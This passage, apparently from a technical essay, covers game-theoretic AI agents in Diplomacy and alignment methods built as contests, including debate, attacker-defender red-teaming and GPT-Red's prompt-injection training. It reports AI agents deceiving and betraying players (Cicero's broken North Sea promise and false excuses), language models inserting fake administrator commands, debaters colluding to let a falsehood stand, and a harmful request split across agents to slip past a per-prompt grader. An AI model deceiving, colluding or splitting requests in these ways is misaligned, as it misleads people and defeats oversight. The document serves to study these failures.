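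SearchBot's success shows that regret matching can work well in a game that requires cooperation, at least when the agent's expectations about other players come from human games.

### How DORA learns

DORA gets no such expectations. It starts with two randomly set networks, one that estimates each player's score from a position and one that proposes orders. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA can consider only a tiny fraction of them. In each position of a self-play game, it does the following:

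1. The proposal network suggests up to 50 sets of orders for each player.
2. Regret matching looks for an equilibrium of a game that lasts only this turn, with the value network's estimates as payoffs.
3. DORA varies the best orders by changing those of a few neighbouring units. If a variation would earn a player more against the equilibrium, DORA adds it to the list and calculates the equilibrium again. This is called a double-oracle step.
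4. All players follow the equilibrium, with some random exploration.
5. Training moves the proposal network towards the equilibrium strategies and the value network towards the equilibrium payoffs.

The change to the value V(s) of a position s is

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α × [r(s) + γ × the sum of σ(a)V(f(s, a)) over all combinations of orders a].

Here σ(a) is the probability of combination a in the equilibrium, f(s, a) is the position it leads to, and r(s) is any immediate reward. The number α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much future results count.

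Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this method, which stores a value for every position and considers every legal order, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In those games, all equilibria of a one-turn game have the same value, but with seven players their values can differ. The equilibrium that the search finds in one position then affects the estimated values of all the positions that lead to it, so chance results early in training can shape the whole strategy.

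### France against Austria

The two-player version keeps the full map and the same victory condition, but only France and Austria play. Five human players, including the one ranked first on the website, played 26 official games against DORA after as many practice games as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Corrected for the luck of its own random choices, its overall score was 78%, with a standard error of 4 points.

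Although superhuman, DORA was far from an equilibrium and, like KataGo, easy for a trained opponent to beat. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an exploiter that started from DORA's own networks and continued the same kind of training, but learned best responses to a fixed DORA instead of equilibria. It won 90.5% of games, compared with a benchmark of 50%. Letting DORA use the double-oracle step during play reduced this only to 85.8%. An exploiter trained with a simpler method won 77.0%, so relying on that weaker test would have made DORA look much safer.

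### The seven-player game

For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller network and added double-oracle steps only after a first stage of training, because games took four to five times longer and each equilibrium required more computation. The comparison with the two-player version is therefore close but not exact.

The researchers also trained a human-initialized agent. It learned values the same way, but both of its networks were first trained on human games. The original human-trained network kept proposing the orders in training games, which limited how far the agent could drift from human play.

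The table shows the average score of one agent among six copies of another. An equal share is 14.3%.

| One copy | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six human-initialized agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialized agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A single ranking by skill cannot explain these results. One SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, so DORA is not simply weaker. But one DORA scored 11.0% against six SearchBots, about two standard errors below an equal share, so it is not simply stronger either. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) report that DORA did similarly in a later tournament against people, averaging 13%.

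The human-initialized agent shows how much the starting point matters. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, over three times DORA's score. It also dominated when one SearchBot played against six copies of it, so it was clearly stronger than SearchBot. Yet it scored only 3.2% among six DORAs, and DORA scored 2.2% among six copies of it.

The most direct test used two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed. One agent scored 7.5% (standard error 1.0 point) against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% (standard error 0.7 points) in the reverse test. In a two-player constant-sum game, two agents that alternate sides cannot both score below an equal share, because their scores add up to 100%. Both DORA agents did, so a difference in skill alone cannot explain the results.

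Each DORA agent averages 14.3% when playing among its own copies. By MacQueen and Wright's measure, the weaker result implies a vulnerability of at least 11.1 percentage points, more than three quarters of its payoff among copies. The unfamiliar players that caused this loss had learned by the same method, and they had not agreed to collude and were not trying to exploit anyone.

### Are these incompatible equilibria?

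Bakhtin and colleagues infer that separate runs reach different equilibria, at least approximately, and that each equilibrium works only among players who share it. The scores fit this well, because at an equilibrium no outsider can average more than an equal share among six copies, and a lone outsider did badly among six DORAs in every match. But these outsiders had not trained to beat DORA, so the scores are stronger evidence of incompatible habits than of equilibria. An exploiter trained against six DORAs could test the equilibrium claim, and the two-player result suggests that it might well average more than an equal share.

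Network design is an unlikely cause. Bakhtin and colleagues retrained SearchBot with DORA's type of network, and the retrained agent scored 13.9% among six ordinary SearchBots and 0.5% among six DORAs.

The search during play is also unlikely to cause the clash on its own. Gray and colleagues ran SearchBot's regret matching twice in the same positions and averaged the two results. The average was about as close to an equilibrium as each result alone, which suggests the two were compatible. But both searches used the same imitation network, so this is weak evidence about agents whose networks learned separately.

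Too little training is a more serious possibility. An early version trained from scratch scored 3.5% among six SearchBots after 300,000 updates. It reached 8.0% after 60,000 more updates with double-oracle steps, and the final DORA reached 11.0% after 600,000 updates. The scores were still rising, so a longer run might have passed 14.3%. An undertrained agent might also choose badly in positions that never arise when it plays its own copies. Agents from two separate runs could then play badly together even without incompatible equilibria.

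The human-initialized agents provide some evidence against this explanation. The table shows their scores in games with six SearchBots as training went on, with either the original human proposals or proposals that changed during training.

| Training updates | Human proposals kept | Proposals updated |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.3% | not reported |
| 100,000 | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| 300,000 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

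More training lowered the scores, and so did letting the proposals change. Both results would be expected if self-play moves agents away from human habits, but they could also mean that the agents became weaker in general. A match between early and late versions could check for this.

DORA's search may also have been too narrow. In the two-player version, an earlier agent rated France's position as strong, but its search had missed two Austrian replies, out of more than four million, that destroyed a French army. Human opponents soon found them. Double-oracle steps fixed this mistake, but they add only orders that do well against the moves predicted for DORA's own copies. An order to support a move that those copies never make looks useless in training, even if it would win an ally among other players. A narrow search can therefore cause the same failure as an unfamiliar convention.

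Researchers could separate these explanations by telling DORA the other six players' strategies during play, without changing its networks or its list of possible orders. If its score rose to an equal share or more, wrong expectations about the others would be the main problem. If it stayed low, the cause would more likely be missing orders or bad estimates of positions. Researchers could also use Paquette and colleagues' measure to count effective support between the lone agent and the other six, since a clash of conventions should make such support rare.

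Researchers could test the role of training by playing many separate runs against each other at several stages. Scores should rise towards 14.3%, an equal share, if the agents need more training, and stay low if their conventions are incompatible. Anthony and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that began by imitating humans. For each of their three methods, agents from separate runs averaged between 12.7% and 14.4% against one another. This suggests that a shared human starting point keeps separate runs compatible, although the training method and the scoring also differed from DORA's. Bakhtin and colleagues compared only one pair of runs from scratch, which shows that such runs can be badly incompatible but not how often they are.

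## Diplomacy agents anchored to human play

Diplomacy agents that started from human games did not stay compatible with people, because self-play drew them away from human habits. Researchers fixed this by penalizing the agent for straying from an anchor policy, which is a model of human play. The agent still looks for orders that raise its score, but it must weigh them against this penalty. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method of this kind. Two later programs, Diplodocus and Cicero, used variants of piKL to play at the level of strong human players.

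### Score minus a penalty

For player i, with strategy πᵢ and anchor policy τᵢ, piKL replaces the expected payoff uᵢ with

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × the sum of πᵢ(a) × log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over all actions a.

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the KL in the name), which measures how far the strategy is from the anchor. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as the player puts more probability on actions that people rarely choose. λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

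Before each turn, the program simulates many rounds of that turn and updates every player's strategy in a way that resembles Hedge. In each round,

πᵢ(a) is proportional to e^[(Q(a) + λ log τᵢ(a)) / (κ + λ)].

Q(a) is the average payoff that action a would have earned against the others' choices so far, and κ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Once κ is negligible, each action's weight is τᵢ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), which is how often people choose the action multiplied by a factor that rises with its average payoff.

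Suppose in some position people support a neighbour 80% of the time and attack it 20% of the time. Supporting leads to an average final score of 20%, and attacking to 30%. With λ = 0.1, supporting has a weight of 0.8 × e² = 5.91 and attacking has a weight of 0.2 × e³ = 4.02. The player therefore attacks with probability 4.02/9.93, or about 40%. The table shows the effect of other values of λ.

| λ | Probability of attacking | Average score |
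|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22.2% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 24.0% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 30.0% |

The player nearly copies human play, including its mistakes, when the penalty is high, and pursues score almost exclusively when it is low. But at any penalty above zero, the player never chooses an action that has zero probability under the anchor.

Jacob and colleagues prove that, in games with any number of players, piKL's long-run divergence from its anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the highest possible payoff. This limit is loose. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it would let an agent always choose an action that people choose once in 22,000 times. Their proof that piKL approximates a Nash equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games, and the approximation can get worse as λ rises. With seven players, piKL ensures low regret on the penalized payoffs, but this does not guarantee the agent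 any particular score.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and was about 6% more accurate. In games where Jacob and colleagues drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs, piKL had an average score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for regret matching without a penalty, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The penalty therefore did not weaken the program, but the gain was small when the program used it only during play.

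### Diplodocus

Bakhtin and colleagues then built the penalty into training. Their program, Diplodocus, learns much as DORA does, but it uses piKL instead of regret matching and keeps its anchor policy fixed throughout.

People differ in how closely they follow common habits, so in every round of its calculations Diplodocus draws a λ at random for each player. During play it draws from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, but it chooses its own orders using only 0.0001. It therefore models the others as more human-like than itself. In the example above, it would predict that a player with λ = 0.1 attacks 40% of the time, while it would itself practically always attack. The design assumes that other players will treat the program as a typical player because they don't know what they are facing. On the first turn Diplodocus uses larger values, which makes its openings more varied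 and more like people's.

A simpler approach is to train a best response to the imitation network. Bakhtin and colleagues built such an agent, BRBot, for comparison, and give two reasons to expect it to do worse. The imitation network blunders more than people do, so BRBot learns to rely on mistakes that real opponents won't make. It also misjudges positions that a player can hold only through accurate play.

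Bakhtin and colleagues tested both approaches in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, whom they paid by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled. Two versions of Diplodocus took part, which differed in the penalties used in training. The ranks below cover the 43 participants with at least five games and come from a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the power played.

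| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error (points) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too large to conclude that Diplodocus outperforms the best people, or to separate it clearly from BRBot. The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of about 5.7 points, while its gap to DORA is 14 points, almost three standard errors. So the tournament is good evidence for using human data, but weak evidence for piKL's way of using it. The contractor also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early.

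Games among programs provide better evidence for piKL. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%, while BRBot averaged 18%, each with a standard error of one point. In Hanabi, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) likewise found that an anchored agent played better with people than a best response to imitated human play did.

As training went on, DORA and an agent that merely started from networks trained on human games became worse at predicting human orders. Diplodocus-High kept predicting them well while its score against six human-like programs rose. All these agents had the same network design and used the same search in the test, so drift from human habits seems to be a large part of why DORA failed.

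### How Cicero ties messages to moves

In full-press Diplomacy, players also negotiate in private messages. Human data is indispensable here, because agents that learn only from each other have no reason to arrive at English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, a program from Meta that joins a language model to a piKL planner. They trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. In each turn Cicero does the following:

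1. A network trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. These predictions are the anchor policies, so if England promises to withdraw a fleet, its anchor shifts towards withdrawal.
2. piKL adjusts the predictions for each player's interests. A promise that it would pay England to break therefore counts for less.
3. Cicero picks the orders that do best against these predictions, with a small penalty (λ = 0.003) for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation.
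4. It combines these orders with the orders it would like the recipient to choose, among those the recipient is likely to accept. The language model writes candidate messages to fit this combination, called the intent.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.
6. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest orders when the turn ends.

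Cicero's developers trained its language model to follow an intent by labelling every training message with the orders its sender seemed to be announcing. They produced the labels with a network trained only on exchanges in which a lie detector had classified the players as truthful. Experts rated 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages as consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the board nor the intent.

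Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league, with an average score of 25.8%, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its developers note that this score is more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. That comparison somewhat overstates Cicero's advantage, because the opponents' average falls whenever Cicero's rises. Cicero's score was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

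### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI's page about the program presents honesty as a source of its strength. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed the game transcripts and reached the opposite conclusion in *AI Deception*.

In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. Another time, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

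The two sides apply different tests. Cicero's developers tried to make each message match the orders Cicero planned when it sent the message. But Cicero recalculates after every message, so it can make a promise that passes this test and break it minutes later. Park and colleagues also require the agent to keep its commitments. They count systematically producing false beliefs for some purpose other than truth as deception, whether or not the system has intentions. A change of plan could explain the broken agreement about troops, but it doesn't explain the North Sea promise well, because Cicero made the deal with Germany first.

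Cicero's design allows such cases. Its planner supplies intended orders only for the current turn. A network that imitates people supplies them for later turns, so nothing ensures that Cicero will do what it promises for next year. Excuses and mentions of a girlfriend don't involve orders, so the intended orders don't constrain them.

The filter on expected score adds another gap. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player and co-author of the Cicero paper, describes it in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour. When Cicero planned to attack someone, its honest messages would have revealed the attack, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. After a move that annoyed an ally, Cicero often apologized in the next turn for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this excuse from human games. Players often accepted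 it and kept cooperating.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured Cicero's conduct in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20. Its copies held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong.

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a commitment that the sender broke | 0.76% | 1.5% |
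| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that the recipient took for lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

By this count Cicero broke commitments less often than people did, though people trusted it less. Neither figure settles the dispute. Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real. The software checks whether players' moves match the ones they announced, which is the kind of honesty Cicero's developers aimed for, so it misses betrayed alliances and false excuses. The recipients' suspicions are no better as evidence, because they correctly identified only five lies in 2,276 messages between people.

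Wongkamjan and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that honesty made Cicero strong. They ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, and in each game three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained them 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages may matter more in games with people, which this experiment did not test.

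### Language models in full-press Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play full-press Diplomacy from a text description of the board, without a separate planner or any training on the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 this way in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model. Larger models generally scored higher. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

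To measure reliability, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o pick out France's promises and a second copy check them against France's next orders. Over eight games per model, average betrayal rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The table shows the share of promises broken, by type.

| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support a unit |
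|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom. Mistakes could explain part of this pattern. Support orders are easy to get wrong, so a model can try to keep a promise of support and fail, and the judge counts failures to act as betrayals. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another. These figures also don't show that language models are less honest than Cicero, because they are shares of promises, while Wongkamjan's team counted broken commitments as a share of all messages.

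*When Agents Lie* (2026) distinguishes deceit from a change of mind. It records each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action, and calls a broken commitment premeditated only if the announcement already differed from the plan. This test would distinguish the North Sea promise from the agreement about troops in Cicero's transcripts, provided the logs include the plans.

Simpler games avoid the problem of clumsy orders. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games with three to five players, each played once. Each model was told what it and the others had publicly announced, then chose its action in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and the number of players made almost no difference. Their written reasoning mostly did not acknowledge breaking a promise.

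Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Some of the broken promises also left the group no worse off, as when a player volunteers for a necessary task after everyone has announced that they won't. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models give announcements little weight by default than that they set out to deceive.

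### Different players, different conventions

Anchoring fits an agent to a particular population but does not guarantee it a minimum average score with other players. In the coordination game, where two players score 1 each if their actions match, suppose that people choose action a 90% of the time. An agent fitted to them chooses a and averages 0.9. With players who all choose b, it scores 0, though it could have secured an average of 0.5 by flipping a coin to choose its action.

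Diplodocus took a similar risk when it played Germany. According to Zijlstra, it built mainly fleets and left its border with France weakly defended. This worked very well because most French players did not see a Germany with fleets as a threat and left the border alone. An opponent without that habit could have attacked. The tournament average shows that the gamble paid off against those 62 people, but it doesn't measure how much Diplodocus would lose to players who had learned to exploit it.

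Even people may not follow the conventions in the data once they know they could be facing a program. Players in Wongkamjan's games knew this, and they marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. The people in Cicero's training and league games believed they were playing one another.

Other AI agents may follow different conventions from human players, even if they learned from human text. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used different tactics from people in the same games, and that further training on human messages brought them closer. AI agents also have weaknesses that human games would not reveal. When Duffy and colleagues let models insert fake administrator commands into their messages, this improved the recipient's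 declared attitude towards the sender in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. The recipient was always Mistral Small, so other models may resist better.

If every developer anchored their agents to the same human games, the agents would probably find it easier to coordinate. This would also require a large record of human play, which few settings outside popular games have.

Anchoring agents to the same human play would also carry over human deception. In one no-press game that Zijlstra recalls, Diplodocus played Italy and he played Austria. Diplodocus moved into his territory early on, then repeatedly supported his units when they needed no support, which experienced players read as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it attacked at once. Diplodocus looks only one turn ahead and judges later positions with a trained network,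 so it may not have planned the betrayal from the start, but the unneeded support still helped it because people trust that signal.

Removing lies from the human data would leave the agent easy to deceive, because it would never have seen deception. A developer could instead train one model on all human play, to predict the other players, and a second on honest play only, to anchor the agent's own conduct. Estimates of the other players' interests can help with prediction. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's reward model to detect proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

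Another option is to change the rules. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* gives Diplomacy agents a protocol for negotiating binding contracts, so they don't need to trust each other's promises. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a running league in which language models play all seven powers, does not enforce promises but lets players attach pledges that a computer can check. When a player breaks a pledge, the game marks the betrayal on the map. But players know each other only by the names of their powers, so a reputation lasts for only one game.

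## Alignment methods built as two-player contests

Diplomacy agents faced six other players at once. Several methods for aligning language models avoid that difficulty by training the model in a two-sided contest, to which von Neumann's theorem can apply. After training, however, the model interacts with many users and agents who were not part of that contest.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue about whether an answer is correct, and a human judge picks the winner, so one side wins what the other loses. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, honesty is the best strategy. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

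Real debaters have limited computing power too. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a 2024 protocol keeps both the debaters' and the judge's work within polynomial time. But a dishonest debater can still make an "obfuscated argument", which splits a false claim into many steps, one of which is wrong, so that the opponent knows there is an error but cannot find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the roles to deal with this. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into steps, and Bob, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. Alice then picks a step and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If an argument has 100 steps and Bob cannot tell which one is wrong, he can give each step a probability of 99%. If the steps were independent, all 100 would hold only 37% of the time, so the argument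 would be weak support for the claim. Alice gains nothing by disputing one of Bob's probabilities unless she knows more than he does about where the error is.

The protocol works for stable questions, where small errors in the steps' probabilities do not change the answer much. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, but correct arguments may also fail. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the protocol's guarantee holds only on average and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier protocols used. It proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of questions.

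Debate depends more on the premise about training than on the other two. There are so many possible arguments that training may never find the honest strategy, and then an honest debater's guarantee is of little use. Compatibility with unfamiliar agents matters less, because a developer can train both debaters. The guaranteed floor is the honest side's ability to win, which also depends on the judge. *The Oversight Game* reports that in 2024 experiments, weak language models could supervise stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability was too large.

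### Attackers and defenders

Other methods train a defender against an attacker that writes prompts meant to make the defender misbehave. In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both roles. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a refusal and more for a good response, while the attacker receives the opposite. Liu and colleagues use this method to prove that equilibrium implies safe responses. If some prompt always produced an unsafe response, an attacker could send it every time, and the defender would always earn −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

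Wen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *MAGIC* that this guarantee holds only in expectation. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts to which the defender's best response is a refusal, worth 0. The defender responds to some other prompt with a good answer, worth 1, nine times in ten and an unsafe one, worth −1, the tenth time. The attacker has no reason to send that prompt, because the defender would average 0.8 on it instead of 0. This can be an equilibrium, yet a user who sends the prompt gets an unsafe response 10% of the time.

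Wen and colleagues therefore require the defender to give a best response to every prompt, including those that the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe fallback response, the defender never gives a response that the grader considers unsafe. But they concede that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn.

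The defender's obvious fallback is to refuse, but developers also penalize models for refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues treat this penalty as a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and maintain that their theorem applies unchanged. However, their proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which the rule forbids. The proof therefore works only if a defender can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

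Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against zero-sum payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The training also penalizes both models for moving away from their original versions, much as Diplodocus was penalized for moving away from its anchor. This penalty gives the game a single equilibrium without making it zero-sum. It also leaves some probability on every response the original model might give, so unsafe responses become rarer but remain possible.

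No one has proved that any of these methods trains a language model all the way to the equilibrium, but the training still helps. The table shows how often two kinds of automated attack succeeded before and after Self-RedTeam training.

| Model | Single message, before | Single message, after | Several turns, before | Several turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% | 14.8% | 88% | 62% |
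| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% | 18.5% | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% | 10.8% | 76% | 66% |

The multi-turn figures come from only 50 harmful behaviours, so the 7B model's improvement amounts to four behaviours. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends a single message during training, which may explain why the defence is weaker against longer conversations. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains attackers that adapt over several turns, with a reward for each turn.

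*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI. The model GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that another model reads. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. It found working attacks on every earlier model in that series. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against that model succeeded in a set of scenarios held out of training. On other held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted about 50% to 89% of attempts.

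This is strong evidence that the training works, but it doesn't bound what a better attacker could achieve. As with KataGo, a weakness can remain if the training opponent never finds it.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback is closer to the original theorem. Two copies of a model answer the same question, and each copy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers its answer. The two probabilities add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. At equilibrium, users prefer the model's answer to any rival model's at least half the time.

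The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives every answer a score and trains the model to score higher. This assumes people's preferences fit a single ranking. But one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The equilibrium of the two-player contest then mixes the three answers, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Because the game has two players and a constant sum, this method satisfies all three premises in theory, and 50% is a true floor. But the floor applies only to comparisons between answers, and only if the model of users' preferences is accurate. It doesn't guarantee how well the trained model will do when it negotiates with other agents or shares a task with them.

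The equilibrium can also fail users with minority preferences. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. The equilibrium is to answer A every time. Giving each user ten answers to choose from doesn't help, because all ten are A, and the 40% who prefer B would still choose a rival that offers it. A model that chose A with probability 55% and drew two answers would do much better. About 88% of users would find at least one of its answers as good as the rival's, whether the rival offered A or B.

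Cai and Zheng designed their game with k + 1 players to produce this kind of variety. It guarantees that k answers beat a rival's single answer at least k/(k + 1) of the time. This follows from symmetry. If every player draws one answer from the same strategy, each has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of giving the user's favourite, and at equilibrium a rival can't improve on that by changing its answer.

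With more than two players, no-regret self-play has no general guarantee of reaching this equilibrium. Cai and Zheng avoid this problem by showing that, for a broad class of preferences, a two-player zero-sum game gives the same k/(k + 1) guarantee. One side draws k answers and the other draws one. Because the game has only two sides, an existing learning method converges to the equilibrium. Cai and Zheng have not tested the method on language models.

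### Self-play for general skill

Developers also use zero-sum games to improve models' reasoning, without making any claim about safety. In GameSmith, Li and colleagues have a language model write new games, but fixed code assigns the rewards so that every game is zero-sum. A second model uses each game's description to implement it independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions disagree. The researchers judge the trained model by reasoning tests rather than by how much an opponent could win from it, so whether training reaches an equilibrium hardly matters for their purpose.

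It matters more in games played through conversation. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to negotiate through self-play against copies of itself. Its training reward rose while its win rate against a fixed outside model, Gemini 2.0, fell. The copies had settled into play that nearly always produced the same result. Learning stopped because the method learns from the difference between each result and the expected one, and that difference was close to zero. Stronger rewards for rare outcomes raised the model's average win rate against three outside models to 32%, compared with 17% for an earlier self-play method.

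Some of this training deliberately avoids pure opposition. In SPADE, one model both designs tasks and solves them. Liu and colleagues reward the designer according to how much a hint improves the solver's result, which favours tasks that are difficult but possible. A designer rewarded only for the solver's failures could set impossible tasks.

### Shared weights, shared goals and outsiders

Developers define the payoffs in an alignment contest to be zero-sum, but the models may end up pursuing other goals. Suppose each debater values winning at 1 and losing at −1, but also values the judge accepting a certain false answer at 3. A debater who exposes the falsehood wins and gets 1. One who lets it pass loses the debate but gets 2 in total, and its opponent gets 4. Both do better if the falsehood stands, and the debate looks ordinary to the judge. Two copies of the same model are especially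 likely to share such a goal.

Sharing weights also causes problems during training, because any update that improves the defender changes the attacker too. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing rewards interfere with each other. Paulus and colleagues make the same argument and add that the attacker may refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues found that one model could learn both roles if they scaled the rewards for each role separately. Paulus and colleagues used two separate models and report better results than Self-RedTeam, but they also changed the payoffs and the grading, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights.

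Separate models can still miss the same attacks. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, which was also one of the defenders it trained against. An attack that neither model tends to generate may never appear in training.

The methods also differ in how they treat people outside the contest. Attacker-defender training counts harm to outsiders if the grader can see it in the response. For example, advice on how to hurt someone counts as unsafe even though the victim isn't a player. Nash learning counts only users' preferences, so an answer that pleases users scores well even if it harms other people. In debate, harm to outsiders counts only if the question being debated covers it.

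### A request divided among several agents

Suppose a developer trains a defender that fully satisfies Wen and colleagues' theorem, and a company offers it as a service to other agents. Three of those agents work for someone whose harmful plan requires three pieces of work. Each agent asks the defender for one piece, which has many ordinary uses, and the defender completes all three. The grader would correctly rate each response safe on its own, but together the responses make the plan possible. The agents may not know what the pieces are for.

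The theorem still holds, because it covers one prompt and one response at a time. The harm occurs only when all three responses are present, so no sum of separate scores can represent it. The payoffs in the majority vote game could not be split into separate parts either.

The defender also cannot solve the problem by being more cautious. If one in 1,000 requests like these belongs to a harmful plan, refusing them all turns away 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, which is worthwhile only if preventing the harm is worth more than 999 useful answers.

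### Is the guarantee only for training?

A defender of these methods could reply that the guarantee is meant for training, not deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes a similar argument. Debate rewards honesty during training, and the model may stay honest when it is no longer debating. If so, the number of other agents matters less, because a model can be honest with all of them.

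But an equilibrium isn't enough for this, because the developer must also show that the model stays honest after training. The argument also assumes low stakes, meaning that no single mistake does serious harm. The divided request causes harm even when that assumption holds, since each response is acceptable alone and the harm comes from combining them. Honesty doesn't prevent this either, because the defender can answer all three agents truthfully.

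Anyone who makes this reply about attacker-defender training gives up the main attraction of the theorems, which is that they cover any prompt a deployed model might receive. That leaves the test evidence, which is good but covers a narrower threat. For instance, GPT-Red can alter only one tool response or a limited set of files in each task.

### Can one attacker stand for everyone?

Another reply is that a broad enough attacker can represent any group of agents. This is valid in theory, as it was for an agent trained against one imaginary opponent who controls all the other players. But covering the divided request would require an attacker that controls several conversations and a grader that scores their combined result, and Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red have neither.

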